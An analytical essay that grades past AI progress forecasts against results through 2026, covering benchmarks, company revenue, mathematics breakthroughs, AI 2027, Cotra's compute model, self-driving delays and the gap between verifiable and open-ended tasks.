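
### Eighteen months of forecasts that were mostly too low

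Experts' AGI timelines deserve more weight if their earlier forecasts were accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some of the comparisons involve two benchmarks, FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with known answers) and LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming problems). Another involves *AI 2027*, a scenario published in early 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

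| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
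| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score of 2 percent doubles every six months, it reaches 32 percent after two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another two points every six months would forecast only 10 percent.

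One event, the faster trend after 2024, can explain several of these misses, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as six independent pieces of evidence that experts always underestimate the pace of progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since he expected leading AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

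The panel's newer forecasts may also be too slow. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. A model had reached about three hours before the survey closed, and Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. If the task length keeps doubling about every eight months, it will pass eight hours in spring 2027.

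Forecasters did worst on mathematics. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million prizes. That is 12 years later than the same survey's median for machines that do every task better than people, even though solving such problems is one of those tasks. According to Wladawsky-Berger, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2025 gave AI a 30 percent chance or less of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one by 2040. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

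Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who expected this kind of progress. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

### The claim that language models had no new ideas

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025), Yarrow Bouchard claimed that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and doubted that scaling would change this.

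The claim about the past was already debatable because AlphaEvolve had produced results on open mathematical problems. But the advances were small, so Bouchard could fairly have said that they contained no important new idea.

Bouchard's doubt about the future fared much worse. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Part of the argument still stands. Companies also improved their methods, so the results don't show what scale alone would have done. Results in mathematics also don't show that models can have new ideas in economics or philosophy, which Bouchard also mentioned.

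Other doubters changed their minds. One forecaster had thought language models weren't particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge, but wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that this was "clearly no longer the case" now that the models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one was correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce.

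Amodei's forecast was fairly close, at least for Anthropic. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of the company's coding product said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of its code. Altman's forecast was partly right. In 2025, AI agents made great progress in coding and research, but AI browsers that act on a person's behalf struggled to attract users.

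Todd suggests that anyone who had expected leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long, would have done pretty well. In early 2026, Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Applying the same multiplier gives a date between early 2027 and early 2032. The rule is based on short forecasts about abilities that companies were already improving, so it may underestimate the wait for a problem that needs a new idea.

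*AI 2027* was also too fast overall, though it underestimated revenue. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At that pace, a step that takes a year in the scenario would take 16 months. They also expected growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which would delay later steps further unless AI made up for it.

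Self-driving cars are a clearer case of heavy spending failing to produce a technology on time. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Both missed their deadlines. Companies had spent roughly $100 billion on self-driving by 2022, when Ford abandoned its project. General Motors gave up on its robotaxis in 2024 after spending about $10 billion. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did overcome the barrier. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and by 2025 was carrying paying passengers in several American cities.

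Driving is hard to automate partly because a car must handle rare situations, and engineers can't quickly confirm that it does. American drivers cause about one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its self-driving cars do better, a company would need to drive them about 240 million miles without a death. At 60,000 miles a year per car, this would take 100 cars 40 years and 10,000 cars about five months. A company with enough money could buy 10,000 cars, but it can't responsibly put them on the road until it has good reason to think they are safe.

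Much older forecasts also failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast resembles the resource argument more closely. He predicted that exponential growth in computing would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. He thought this would take about 10 trillion operations per second. The fastest supercomputer passed that mark by 2002, but researchers still lacked the methods and data to produce humanlike abilities.

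Both websites feature predictions that attracted attention, and the archive focuses on failures. Their examples show that confident experts' predictions can be decades too early, but not how often forecasts fail in general.

### The wrong input in Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast compared the compute required for transformative AI with that of various biological processes and gave a median date of about 2050. A 2026 retrospective found that most of its inputs were roughly correct, but that it made one serious error in estimating the speed of algorithmic progress.

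Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. At one halving every 2.5 years, training becomes 16 times as efficient in a decade. Estimates from text-prediction error suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or almost 10,000-fold in a decade, which is about 600 times the gain Cotra assumed. Matching that difference with extra compute alone would take 4.6 years of fourfold annual growth.

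Cotra had little evidence about algorithmic progress. Only one study had tried to measure it, using image recognition, and its estimate, like Cotra's, was far below later ones for language models. Some critics suspect that social pressure influenced the forecast, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs to keep a respectable date even with the right figure for algorithmic progress. This is hard to test. Cotra later moved the forecast earlier, for several reasons besides faster algorithmic progress.

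Nobody can yet say whether 2050 was wrong, but the error in the input is informative because Cotra's forecast relied heavily on compute. The input was probably too slow mainly because researchers improved their methods much faster than expected. This supports expecting AGI earlier, but it doesn't show that money alone was responsible.

### Easy checks and slow institutions

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the effects on society will come more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of those effects more than AI's capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

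Economists seem to expect something similar. Swedroe's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* describes a survey of about 560 economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. About 61 percent of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts' median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5 percent, close to the historical trend.

Slow adoption doesn't delay AGI itself, but institutions can delay it when they slow the research, for example by limiting access to data or delaying new power plants. Kapoor and colleagues also think people can remove some of these bottlenecks. In response to the point that drug trials take years, they want to ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulations.

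Their other main claim, which matters more for AGI timelines, is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are early results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the agents keep failing, automated research will speed up progress less than the agents' results on coding benchmarks suggest.

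In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap in data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that models could complete in real work were much shorter than benchmark trends implied. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends predicted. However, employees may have given newer models messier work, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also had little data from Anthropic.

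Forecasting world events falls between verifiable and open-ended work, because it takes judgement but anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known. AI agents probably now match skilled human forecasters on one benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AI success therefore isn't limited to problems whose answers can be checked immediately, though forecasters still answer precise questions that someone else has written.

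### What a track record supports

AI has beaten forecasts mainly in mathematics, programming and other work that computers can check quickly. Self-driving cars, which needed long tests in the real world, arrived later than forecast. A forecaster should therefore compare a new barrier with past barriers of the same kind.

Suppose critics named twenty barriers, ten where proposed solutions could be checked quickly and ten where checking was slow. Within five years, researchers overcame eight of the first ten but only two of the others. The overall rate is 50 percent, but the next barrier has an 80 percent chance of being overcome in that time if solutions can be checked quickly and a 20 percent chance if they can't. Knowing which group a barrier belongs to is therefore more useful for forecasting than knowing how often critics have been wrong.

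The published record also makes success look more common than it is. People can score a forecast only if it has a clear test, and AI companies find it easiest to train models on tasks with clear tests. If nobody had scored the ten barriers that are slow to check, the recorded success rate would be 80 percent instead of 50.

AI's success in mathematics is a good reason to expect faster progress on quick tests of continual learning, but it is weaker evidence that a model will soon learn a profession over a year of work. Learning a profession is more like driving, where good results in short tests came years before a car that could work without a driver.
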